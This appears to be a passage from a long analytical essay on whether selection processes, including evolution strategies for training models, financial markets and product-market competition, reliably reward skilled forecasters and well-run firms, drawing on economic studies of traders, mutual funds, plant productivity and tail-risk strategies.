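Studies disagree about whether this kind of training makes models lose earlier abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that it does. Ba and colleagues found that those abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on small training sets.

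These experiments show that selection on final results can work across thousands of intermediate steps. But their horizons are long only in the number of steps. A copy finishes its game or puzzle quickly, and researchers can then reset everything and try again. An evolution strategy for pension planning would take decades to produce each score, unless someone built a sufficiently accurate simulation.

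### Slow tests and fast learners

Even if selection is too slow to teach individual decisions, it might still produce good learners. In the Backstop essay's terms, the capture-the-flag programs and the firms described earlier both have a fast inner process that does most of the learning and a slow outer process that checks the results. The outer process only has to favour inner processes that tend to find the right action for each situation, rather than find it itself.

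The essay also gives the example of a network in a T-shaped maze, where the reward is at the end of the left or right arm and occasionally switches sides. Training across many rounds can produce a network that remembers its recent failures and changes sides after a few of them. From then on, it adapts within minutes, with no further training. The essay describes the human brain as a much larger case of the same thing. Evolution produced a brain that can plan for events that happen less than once in a lifetime, or that only a person's descendants will see.

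This is the most promising way for selection to produce long-horizon competence, because the outer test never has to include the particular decision, though it does have to run often enough to shape the learner. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that automated search works best for designing things that are very complicated but quick to run, such as a program that labels images thousands of times a second. A single run of a learning algorithm may take weeks, and such algorithms rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out for themselves. The essay therefore predicts that engineers will design the learning algorithms of advanced AI and leave only a few adjustable settings to automated search. Testing a firm takes even longer than testing a learning algorithm. Bankruptcy might gradually tune how much cash firms hold in reserve, but it could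 hardly design their whole method of planning.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that the inner process makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a human brain for each step of genetic evolution, assuming that the brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes to the next generation through culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. In Pope's view, humans advanced suddenly because they found a way to keep some of it. He argues that AI developers already spend most of their computing power on the inner process and keep the results, so human history gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

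Pope's figures are rough, since they count adjustments without measuring how much a learner gains from each one. They are strong evidence that learning beats selection wherever a learner gets useful feedback within its lifetime, which covers most skills. They are weaker evidence about decisions with almost no feedback. A 30-year-old who promises a pension will make billions of mental adjustments before it falls due, but none of them can come from seeing whether the fund paid out. Until then, the planner has to rely on general reasoning or the records of funds that have already succeeded or failed.

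## Whether financial markets remove unskilled investors

Selection should work best in finance. Traders see results every day, and a bad bet moves money from the person who made it to someone else. Those who forecast badly should therefore lose influence even if they never find out why. If selection is weak or slow even in finance, there is less reason to rely on it where results take decades.

### The market selection hypothesis

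The market selection hypothesis holds that markets shift wealth towards the people with the most accurate beliefs, until those beliefs determine prices. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the field, traces the hypothesis to the arguments of Alchian and Friedman and notes that economists relied on it for decades before anyone examined it formally.

The first formal results were mixed. In 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who all save at the same rate. A trader who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth eventually owns everything, but if nobody follows that rule, the winner need not be the best forecaster. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and showed that if all are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive.

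Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies, in which markets are complete and total wealth stays within fixed limits. Markets are complete when traders can buy, for every possible event, a claim that pays only if that event happens. Under these conditions, among equally patient traders, those with less accurate beliefs see their share of consumption shrink towards zero, whatever their attitude to risk.

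The theorem also covers traders who learn. Suppose two traders both update their beliefs correctly, but one has an extra unknown quantity to estimate. Both eventually learn the truth, but the trader with the extra quantity learns more slowly, and that trader's relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. This loss comes from considering possibilities that turn out not to matter, even though considering them might be valuable if the world changed.

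### Betting on a fair coin

A simple case from the survey illustrates the theorem. Two traders start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin in every round. Both spend the same fraction of their wealth and divide the rest between claims on heads and tails, in proportion to the probabilities they assign to each. One correctly believes heads has a 50% chance, and the other believes it has a 60% chance.

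After heads, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One of each leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original ratio. The expected loss in the logarithm of relative wealth is

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020 per round

so the mistaken trader's relative wealth typically halves every 34 rounds (ln 2 divided by 0.0204). Smaller errors cost disproportionately less. A trader who believes 55% loses only about 0.005 per round and takes 138 rounds to fall by half. Luck also obscures the result for a long time, since the trader who believes 60% still has a 30% chance of being ahead after 34 rounds.

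The price of a claim on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55 and drifts towards 0.50 as the mistaken trader loses money. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the price moves exactly as the beliefs of an ideal learner would if that learner began with the traders' beliefs as rival hypotheses and updated on each toss. The learner has no other hypotheses, so if the only traders present believe 60% and 70%, the price settles at 0.60 instead of the correct 0.50. Selection on wealth therefore sorts existing beliefs, and in this model it cannot make the market better informed than its best-informed trader.

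Some economists have argued that mistaken traders could survive as a group even though each is likely to fail, but Blume and Easley show that in any finite population the group's share of wealth eventually goes to zero. Suppose 1,000 traders each bet on a separate fair coin, believing that heads has a 60% chance. Their expected total wealth relative to accurate traders never falls, because each round multiplies a trader's relative wealth by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the average of those is 1. But that average comes to depend on a few traders whose coins have landed heads about 60% of the time. After 340 rounds, fewer than one trader in 5,000 would have had that many heads, so a group of 1,000 would probably include none.

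In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) found that in a model with infinitely many traders, markets can favour lucky traders with incorrect beliefs over skilled ones, although prices still become efficient. Accurate prices therefore do not prove that the traders who hold the wealth are competent.

### Where the theorem fails

Markets can select for a trader who saves more over one who forecasts more accurately. In the coin example, a trader's long-run success depends on the logarithm of the fraction of wealth saved, minus the loss from inaccurate beliefs. If the accurate trader saves 95% of wealth each round and the mistaken one saves 98%, the extra saving adds 0.031 per round and the error subtracts only 0.020. The mistaken trader's relative wealth then doubles about every 65 rounds, and the price of heads ends up at 0.60.

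Incomplete markets can reverse the result even if traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that returns 2 for every 1 invested. One trader knows this, and another wrongly expects 3. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against the optimist's belief. Over ten rounds, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2%. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but complete markets are a very demanding condition. Hardly anyone trades claims on particular events thirty years ahead, so people with good judgement about such events often can't profit by betting on them.

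If total wealth grows without limit, a trader with worse beliefs can still win if they have a different attitude to risk, because that also affects how much they save as the economy expands. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies traders who have identical preferences and differ only in their beliefs. It finds that growth alone does not overturn the hypothesis, which still holds if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike proportional losses, stays below some limit. If risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer, two traders can disagree ever more sharply about the odds and still consume similar amounts.

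Irrational traders can also keep influencing prices after losing nearly all their wealth. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003), a very pessimistic trader bets heavily on disasters. In one illustration with 400 periods, the rational trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth by period 100, yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock is still about five times as volatile as it would be if everyone were rational. A small amount of money can greatly affect the price of bets on very unlikely events, and those events matter to the stock's value because money would be so valuable if they happened. This result depends on the setting, since traders in the model consume only at the end. In a 2009 model where traders consume throughout, Kogan and colleagues found no lasting influence on prices, by a stricter definition, if relative risk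 aversion is bounded.

### Decades or centuries

Even if all its conditions hold, the theorem only describes what happens eventually. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) calibrated a model in which some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate, and found selection "excessively slow". *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, by Easley and Yang, reports that Yan's mistaken investors take hundreds of years to lose half their share of wealth. If the share halves over 200 years, it shrinks by only about 0.35% a year.

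Easley and Yang found that wealth shifts at similar speeds away from investors who have correct beliefs but are unusually averse to losses. After 100 years, such an investor typically still has more than half of their original share. But a loss-averse investor who is 2% more patient than the others can take over instead. Loss-averse investors can lose their influence on prices much sooner than their wealth, because they may stop buying stocks and leave others to set the price.

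*Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) models many assets, whereas earlier studies modelled one, and reaches a very different estimate. In its calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, a disadvantage of roughly 12% a year.

In the coin example, a trader who misjudged ten independent coins in every round, and bet on all of them, would lose half of his relative wealth in 3.4 rounds instead of 34. The speed of selection depends on how many separate bets a skill affects. Someone who picks stocks badly makes many mistakes a year, so selection may work against them within a career. A mistaken view of how fast the economy will grow over several decades is closer to one large bet, so Yan's estimate is probably the better guide to long-horizon judgement.

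### Day traders who lose and continue

Day traders, who buy and sell the same stock within a day, get much faster feedback than the investors in these models. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analysed every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average month, almost 140,000 people day traded, just under 1% of the adult population. As a group, they lost money after trading costs in all 15 years. Their average loss was 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after.

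Selection did operate among day traders. More than three quarters quit within two years, and those who had lost 0.85% to 0.9% a day were 72% more likely to quit at any given time than those who were barely in profit. But traders who had lost 0.25% to 0.3% a day were only 6% more likely to quit, even though losing 0.3% a day would use up about a quarter of a stake in 100 days of trading.

Nearly all experienced day traders continued even after losing money. Among people who had day traded on at least 50 days, 95.3% of those with past losses traded again within the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those with past profits. Traders with a record of losses accounted for 72% of all day trading by value. Barber and colleagues estimate that 97% of day traders could expect to lose money, and that only the most experienced and profitable, less than 3% of the total, could expect to gain.

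The market selection theorems assume that losses shrink a trader's stake until it hardly matters. But a day trader with a salary can keep adding money, and Friedman acknowledged that outside support of this kind could keep a failing business alive. Some day traders may also regard their losses as the price of entertainment. Barber and colleagues cite evidence that individuals in Taiwan traded less after the government introduced a national lottery. Others may credit their gains to skill and their losses to bad luck, and so misjudge their ability even when their record is clear.

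Brazilian data look much the same. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020), in *Day Trading for a Living?*, followed people who began day trading equity futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who persisted for more than 300 days, 97% lost money.

### Skill that investors cannot see

Mutual funds, which pool many investors' savings under a professional manager, are a better test of selection among experts. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied American share funds from 1984 to 2006. With thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by chance, so Fama and French simulated how widely results would spread if no fund had any skill, and compared this with the actual spread. Few funds appeared skilled enough to cover their costs. When they added back the fees, they found signs that the very best managers had real skill and that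 the very worst harmed returns.

This pattern could arise even if selection had filled the industry with good managers, as Berk and Green (2004) showed in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In their model, investors move money to managers with good records, but each manager has a limited supply of good ideas, so returns fall as the fund grows.

Suppose one manager can beat the market by 4% with a very small fund, another can beat it by 2%, and each loses one percentage point of this edge for every $1 billion under management. Both charge a 1% fee. Investors keep adding money until the first fund reaches $3 billion and the second $1 billion. Each manager then beats the market by 1% before fees, so investors in both funds earn the market return after fees. The difference in skill shows up in the size of the funds rather than in investors' returns. The absence of lasting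 outperformance is therefore weak evidence that managers lack skill or that investors fail to reward it.

Berk and Green's model predicts that investors break even after fees, but Fama and French found that investors in active funds as a group trailed the market by about the amount of their costs. Too much money evidently stays with managers who do not earn their fees. The model also assumes that investors can recognise skill from past returns. This could take 36 years for a manager with an edge of 2% a year, given the amount of luck assumed earlier. Some funds also have excellent records only because a rare loss has not yet occurred.

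### New entrants and imitators

The theorems describe a fixed set of traders, but real markets keep receiving new ones. The number of day traders in Taiwan showed no clear trend between 1997 and 2006 although most of them quit within two years, so newcomers must have replaced those who left. Barber and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple example. Each year 21 people start to trade, of whom one is skilled. The 20 unskilled traders lose money and quit after a year, while the skilled one stays for ten. Selection therefore raises the skilled share from about 5% of newcomers to 33% of everyone trading at any time, or 10 people out of 30. The share stays at 33% as long as the same mix of people keeps arriving. In the Taiwanese data, traders with a record of profits made up only about 5% of the total throughout 1995 to 2006.

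The share could keep rising if newcomers learned from successful traders, but copying the most successful one can be a losing strategy. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, analyses a market in which two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other and a third always adopts the beliefs of whoever is ahead. The imitator switches only after the new leader has outperformed the old one, and so follows the wrong trader during every change of lead. The accumulated losses ruin the imitator even if trading costs nothing. Copying works better if one trader stays in the lead, as a more accurate forecaster eventually would.

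Imitation can also change which traits succeed. *Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) presents a model in which investors with higher returns are more likely to pass their style on to others. Several styles can coexist indefinitely in this model, and psychological forces such as conformity and a taste for novelty also affect which ones people adopt. The styles that survive are good at spreading but don't necessarily make investors rich, and Hirshleifer and colleagues compare them to a virus that spreads at the expense of its hosts.

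## Whether product markets remove badly run firms

Markets for goods and services might remove poor performers more reliably than financial markets do, because a factory that loses money still has to pay its workers and suppliers, while a day trader with a salary can keep losing money for years. Economists have tested this idea against the records of individual factories and firms, mostly in manufacturing.

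### Productivity gaps within an industry

Firms in the same industry differ greatly in productivity, which they would not do if competition quickly removed the badly run ones. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is above five to one.

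These figures are for total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. The measure covers everything that affects output apart from the recorded inputs, so it reflects the quality of the workers and luck as well as good management.

Part of each gap is temporary. In the studies Syverson surveys, about 60% to 80% of a plant's lead carries over from one year to the next. At that rate, half of any lead would disappear within about one and a half to three years. But random errors in the data make leads look shorter-lived than they are. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, cite several studies in which plants near the top of their industry tended to stay there.

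Syverson adds that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined. Selection therefore tends to raise an industry's productivity, but this finding doesn't establish how much of the industry's improvement comes from selection.

### Improvement within firms and shifts between them

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve, because better firms gain share from worse ones, or because new firms replace old ones. Suppose an industry has two firms with 50 workers each. One makes 120 units per worker and the other makes 80, so the average is 100. A year later both firms make two more units per worker, and the better firm employs 55 of the 100 workers. The average is now 104. Two of the four extra units per worker come from improvement within the firms, and the other two come from the shift of workers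 to the better firm.

With entry and exit included, one common version of the calculation is

ΔP = Σ s̄ Δp + Σ (p̄ − P̄) Δs + Σ s(p − P̄) for entrants − Σ s(p − P̄) for firms that close

where P is the industry's productivity, p is a firm's productivity, s is its share of the industry, and a bar marks an average of the first and last years. The first two sums cover firms present in both years.

Another version uses starting values instead of averages and corresponds closely to Price's equation. Shifts in share and closures together make up Price's selection term, since a firm that closes has a fitness of zero. Changes within surviving firms make up the transmission term. New firms fall outside the equation unless researchers can trace them to a parent firm.

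### Weak selection in four countries

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts of employment between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. The rest came from changes within firms. The researchers could not identify entry and exit in the data, so these figures cover only continuing firms.

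These shares can be roughly converted into a growth advantage. Suppose productivity rises 3% a year and a tenth of that, 0.3 percentage points, comes from shifts between firms. In these data, the logarithm of a firm's productivity has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A firm one standard deviation above the average would then grow faster than the average firm by about 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 percentage points, a year. At that rate, such firms would need more than 750 years to grow from 1% of an industry to half.

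The American and British figures are no higher than the French one, although many people would expect selection to be harsher in freer markets. No industry showed strong selection in all four countries. In textiles, shifts between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced growth in the other three countries.

Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether the sales of more productive firms grew faster. In the median industry, productivity explained from 14% of the variance in growth rates in the United Kingdom to 19% in France. Bottazzi and colleagues had earlier found that relative productivity explained only about 3% to 5% of the variance among French and Italian manufacturers. Their method compared each firm with its own average, so it left out any advantage that a firm kept throughout the period.

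Selection can be strong even when lasting differences in productivity explain little of the variance in firms' yearly growth, because luck can dominate in any one year and still average out over decades. Suppose yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and lasting differences in productivity explain 4% of the variance. A firm one standard deviation above average in productivity would then grow six percentage points a year faster than the average firm, which would be very strong selection.

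The better evidence for weak selection is that sales growth followed changes in productivity and hardly depended on its level. Growth was about 0.2 percentage points faster when a firm's productivity was 1% higher that year, but about 0.2 points slower when its productivity had been 1% higher the year before. A firm that was consistently more productive than its rivals therefore grew almost no faster. Even the link with changes may be partly mechanical, because the study measured productivity as value added per worker. An unexpected rush of orders would raise both sales and productivity before the firm hired anyone.

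Dosi and colleagues suggest that firms compete in smaller submarkets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so comparing their makers' productivity gives little idea of which will win customers. Selection within each submarket could then be stronger than these figures imply. But Syverson found an average gap of nearly two to one within much narrower industries, so finer categories would probably not remove the puzzle.

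Selection was somewhat stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees. Shifts between firms accounted for a larger share of the productivity growth from small firms than of the growth from large ones in 18 of 20 comparable British industries and 10 of 11 American ones. The pattern was much weaker in France (11 of 20) and Germany (9 of 16). Small firms often find it harder to borrow, which may leave them less able to survive their mistakes.

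### Plants that open and close

Foster and colleagues used census data on American manufacturing plants, which do record entry and exit. They divided the growth of total factor productivity between 1977 and 1987, about 10% in all, in two ways:

| Source of growth | Using starting shares | Using average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts of output between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
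| Plants changing in both productivity and share | 34% | divided between the rows above |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

The choice of method greatly changes the first three rows but hardly affects the last one. The length of the period also matters. Studies of yearly changes find a small role for entry and exit because plants that close within a year account for only about 2% of manufacturing employment, while plants that close within ten years account for 28%. The role also varies between countries. Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang (2012) used the same method and attributed 72% of productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing to entry and exit.

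Most of the American contribution came from good plants opening rather than bad plants closing, so these results are weaker evidence for selection than they appear. The plants that closed had produced 22% of output in 1977 and were only about 4% less productive than the plants that survived, so removing them raised average productivity by roughly 0.7%. New plants produced 21% of output in 1987 and were 9% more productive than the surviving plants had been in 1977, which added about 2%. But the surviving plants had improved by 10% by 1987, so the new plants were not unusually productive for their time.

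When the calculation uses starting shares, the gain from closures (about 7% of total growth) roughly cancels the loss from shifts between continuing plants (−8%). Price's selection term is then close to zero, so a plant's productivity in 1977 had almost no effect on its share in 1987. Errors in the output data probably make this estimate too low, and the method that uses average shares gives a small positive figure for the shifts. Still, the result resembles Dosi and colleagues' finding that growth is linked to improving productivity and only weakly to already high productivity.

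Closure was more strongly linked to low productivity among young plants, at least by one measure. Foster and colleagues looked at plants that had opened between 1972 and 1977. Those that closed by 1987 had produced about 12% less per hour of work in 1977 than those that survived, although the two groups hardly differed in total factor productivity. The survivors then caught up with older plants, so the young plants as a group improved through both selection and learning.

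Employment growth is also an unreliable sign of success. The average American steelworker worked in a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985, while the industry's output per hour rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987. Many mills became more productive by shrinking, so judging them by employment would make them look less successful.

### Profit instead of efficiency

Most studies of productivity measure a plant's output by its revenue because they lack data on quantities. Suppose two bakeries each spend $80 on inputs. One bakes 100 loaves and sells them for $1.00 each. The other bakes only 90 but can charge $1.20 because it has no rivals nearby. The second bakery wastes more flour and labour, but its revenue is $108 rather than $100, so it looks more productive in the data and is also more likely to stay open.

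Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand by studying fairly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar, for which they had both prices and physical quantities. They found that more efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies based on revenue underestimate how efficient new plants are.

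Markets of this kind select on profit, which depends on location, reputation and lack of competition as well as on how well a firm is run. A firm's fitness can therefore differ from its competence. A well-placed plant with mediocre managers can outlast a better-run plant whose customers have other choices.

Even profit is only loosely related to growth. Bottazzi and colleagues found that efficient firms earned persistently higher profits than their rivals but grew little faster, if at all. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed a representative group of American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival, and profitability had no significant effect on it. This need not contradict selection on profit, because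 many new firms accept losses while they look for customers, and their early profits may therefore be a poor guide to their prospects.

A firm can also stay open even if its rivals are more profitable. In one model surveyed in *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023), owners gradually learn how productive their firm is and close it once they expect to do better elsewhere. Owners with few alternatives might keep a mediocre business open until they retire.

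### A weaker response since 2000

Several studies suggest that selection on productivity has become weaker. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) considers two possible reasons for a decline in job reallocation, which is the number of jobs that growing businesses create plus the number that shrinking ones destroy, as a share of employment. This rate has fallen in every sector of the American economy since 2000. Businesses may have become more alike, which would give workers less reason to move between them, or they may now expand or shrink less in response to a given difference in productivity.

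The data support the second explanation. Productivity gaps within industries widened, while growth and survival came to depend less on productivity. The change was especially large for young high-tech firms. After 2000, their response to productivity was half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two thirds of its peak in the whole economy. Decker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the weaker response was reducing annual productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by up to two percentage points. They suspect that hiring and dismissing workers has become more costly.

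Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found a similar trend across 19 countries. Job reallocation fell by 21% on average, and in many of the countries firms' employment also became less responsive to productivity. Detailed data on German manufacturers did not support adjustment costs as the explanation. When German firms become more productive, they now raise their profit margins more than they used to and shift further towards labour-saving methods. Customers of less efficient rivals then have less reason to switch, because the better firm keeps more of its advantage as profit instead of cutting prices. Labour-saving methods alone could not explain the European trend, since the reallocation of sales fell about as much as that of jobs.

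In Sweden, the share of firms no more than two years old roughly halved between 2000 and 2020, and the share of firms that closed also fell. In *Rising Misallocation and Declining Business Dynamism*, Akerman and Wong (2026) estimate that movements of labour and capital between firms added about 2.5 percentage points a year to Swedish productivity growth in the early 2000s and about 1.5 points by the late 2010s. Both figures are large compared with the results of Dosi and colleagues, but they measure something different. Akerman and Wong count a gain when resources move to firms with high revenue relative to their costs, which can reflect market power as well as efficiency. They also find that firms that look too small by this measure have higher sales per worker and pay higher wages than other firms, but employ no more people.

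### Bad practice in Indian textile mills

Firms could differ in productivity because of equipment, location or luck, even if each were managed as well as its circumstances allow. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether better management raises productivity through an experiment on large Indian textile firms. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with other plants. The consultants introduced routine methods, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received consulting had opened more plants.

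The main reason the owners had not adopted these practices earlier was a lack of information. Some had never heard of a particular method, and others did not believe it would be profitable. Their firms survived competition because better-run rivals could not easily expand. Owners were reluctant to trust outsiders with senior posts, so the number of male relatives available to manage plants predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. Tariffs on imported cloth also protected the mills.

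Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still better managed than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few to other firms.

Losing half of the practices in about eight years means losing roughly 8% a year. That is above the limit of about 4.8% in the earlier example of a practice that adds 5% a year to growth, so selection could not have preserved such a practice unless plants kept relearning it. The experiment covered only 17 firms in a country with unusually wide productivity gaps, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. But the experiment shows that owners can overlook a large and cheap improvement for years without going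 out of business.

### Routine costs and strategic decisions

Quality control should be one of the easiest skills for a market to select. A mill loses money on defective cloth every week, so even slightly better practice keeps its costs consistently lower. Skill in strategic decisions is usually harder to select, because a firm may choose the site of its main factory or commit to a new technology only once in twenty years.

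A firm that invests wisely in research for the distant future may at first appear less productive than a rival that invests nothing, because research staff add to the payroll for years before they add to output. If the research takes fifteen years to raise output, studies that follow firms for eight or ten years will miss the benefit, and the many firms that close young will not last long enough to receive it.

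A firm can therefore fail because of its everyday costs before anyone learns whether its strategy was sound, and a firm with no strategy can survive because it has a good location. Firms that last are probably somewhat better than average at controlling costs and keeping customers, but their survival is much weaker evidence that they can judge which investments will pay off in thirty years.

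## Strategies that look good until a rare loss

Wasteful habits cost a firm a little every week, so markets can slowly select against them. Other bad strategies raise profits for years and then suddenly ruin the firm. For example, an insurer that charges too little for flood cover will take customers from its careful rivals until there is a flood. Such a strategy has tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Whether selection removes it depends largely on whether all its users suffer the loss together.

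### Separate failures and common shocks

Suppose safe firms grow 5% a year, while risky firms grow 8% but have a 4% chance of ruin each year. The two groups start with equal shares of an industry.

If the failures are independent, about 40 of every 1,000 risky firms fail each year. The group as a whole then grows by only 3.7% a year (1.08 × 0.96 = 1.037), which is slower than the safe firms, and its share of the industry falls to 45% after 17 years. Anyone who counts the failures can also estimate the danger within a year or two, even though no surviving firm has experienced it.

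Suppose instead that the 4% is the yearly chance of a common shock that ruins every risky firm at once. The chance of avoiding it for t years is 0.96^t, which falls to one half after about 17 years. If no shock has occurred by then, the risky firms are 1.61 times as large as the safe ones ((1.08/1.05)^17) and make up 62% of the industry. There is a 20% chance that no shock occurs for 40 years, in which case their share reaches 76%.

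The risky group's expected growth is 3.7% a year whether its firms fail together or independently, but the risk is much harder to measure when they fail together. Observers would need about 73 years without a common shock to rule out a 4% yearly chance of one with 95% confidence. If failures were independent, one year without a failure among 73 risky firms would provide the same evidence.

Funds that copy a successful strategy become more likely to fail at the same time. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) studied a week in which several funds that traded shares by mathematical rules suffered unprecedented losses. They suspect that one large investor had to sell its holdings quickly and that its losses then spread to others. Copies of a single AI model would be an extreme case of this risk because they share its flaws.

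### A fund that sells insurance against crashes

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the financial economist Andrew Lo called for better ways to measure the risks that hedge funds take. He invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good a strategy with a hidden risk of rare, large losses can look. The fund sold put options, which entitle the buyer to sell an investment at a fixed price even if the market has fallen below it. Like an insurer, the seller collects a payment in advance and loses money only if the market falls far enough.

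According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the strategy would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999, with a profit every year. The same sum in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown to $367 million. The strategy required no skill at predicting the market. An investor who saw only the returns could not have known how much the fund would lose in a crash.

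Institutional Investor's *When a Remarkably Consistent Fund Fails* describes a real fund with a similarly smooth record. Dynamic Alpha, which traded S&P 500 options, opened in 2016 and returned a steady 16% a year. After five years it qualified for a ranking of funds, where it placed 21st in 2022 and rose further before it failed. Five years is a short test for this kind of danger, because a fund with a 4% chance of ruin each year would have an 82% chance of surviving that long.

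Sellers of insurance deserve some payment for the risk they take. *Risk Premia* (2014) compares many investment strategies and finds that those with a greater risk of rare, large losses tend to earn higher returns relative to their volatility. Hedge funds as a group fit the same pattern, which suggests that much of their return is payment for taking that risk. A high return may therefore be fair, but it is not evidence that the manager is skilled.

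### Fees that reward hidden risk

According to Lagziel and Lehrer's *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2010 that it is almost impossible to design fees that reward skilled managers and drive out the others if investors cannot observe how managers invest. This is because an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one's returns by making a hidden bet.

Suppose a skilled manager reliably earns 4% a year more than a safe investment. An unskilled manager could buy the safe investment and add a bet with an expected gain of zero, perhaps by selling options. Each year, the bet adds 4% to the fund with a probability of 1/1.04, or about 96%, and otherwise loses everything. The unskilled manager then has a 68% chance (1/1.04^10) of matching the skilled manager's returns for ten years. Until the loss comes, both managers earn the same under any fee based on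 returns.

A penalty for losses could discourage the bet, but it would have to be very large. If the fund holds $100 million and the manager keeps 20% of the extra return, a successful bet earns the manager $800,000 a year. Success is 25 times as likely as failure, so the penalty for failure must be at least $20 million to offset the expected gain. That would also keep out the many skilled managers who do not have $20 million.

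*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) argues that when people share in gains but not losses, and others judge them only on past results, they have an incentive to hide rare losses. Lagziel and Lehrer cite work by He and colleagues in which Foster and Young's result changes if managers deposit their own money against losses and investors close a fund once its losses reach a set limit. If the limit held losses to 10%, the necessary deposit in the example would fall to $2 million. In a sudden crash, though, a fund may lose far more than the limit before anyone can close it.

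Lagziel and Lehrer show that rewards can favour bad risks even when every manager is skilled. In their example, an investor promises new money to whichever of two firms earns more over the year. One bond pays 5% for certain. Another pays 5.1% with 60% probability and otherwise nothing, for an average of about 3.1%. A firm with the risky bond beats a rival with the safe one 60% of the time, so if firms care mainly about attracting new money, both choose the worse bond.

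The investor could solve this by dividing the new money according to the difference in earnings. A win by 0.1 percentage points would then count for much less than a defeat by five points. But such a plan has to suit the range of possible earnings, and Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the only plan that works in every market ignores results.

### When stricter selection finds less skill

Extreme good luck can also make survivors look more skilled than they are. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, about half of them skilled. Each firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus a fixed amount of luck. In every period the worst-performing 10% closed, and new firms, again half of them skilled, replaced them.

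The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck had a long tail, so that extreme values were fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

The cause is that the performance needed to survive keeps rising as weak firms close. With the two kinds of luck used in the simulation, the share of skilled firms among those above a given level works out as follows:

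| Performance needed | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

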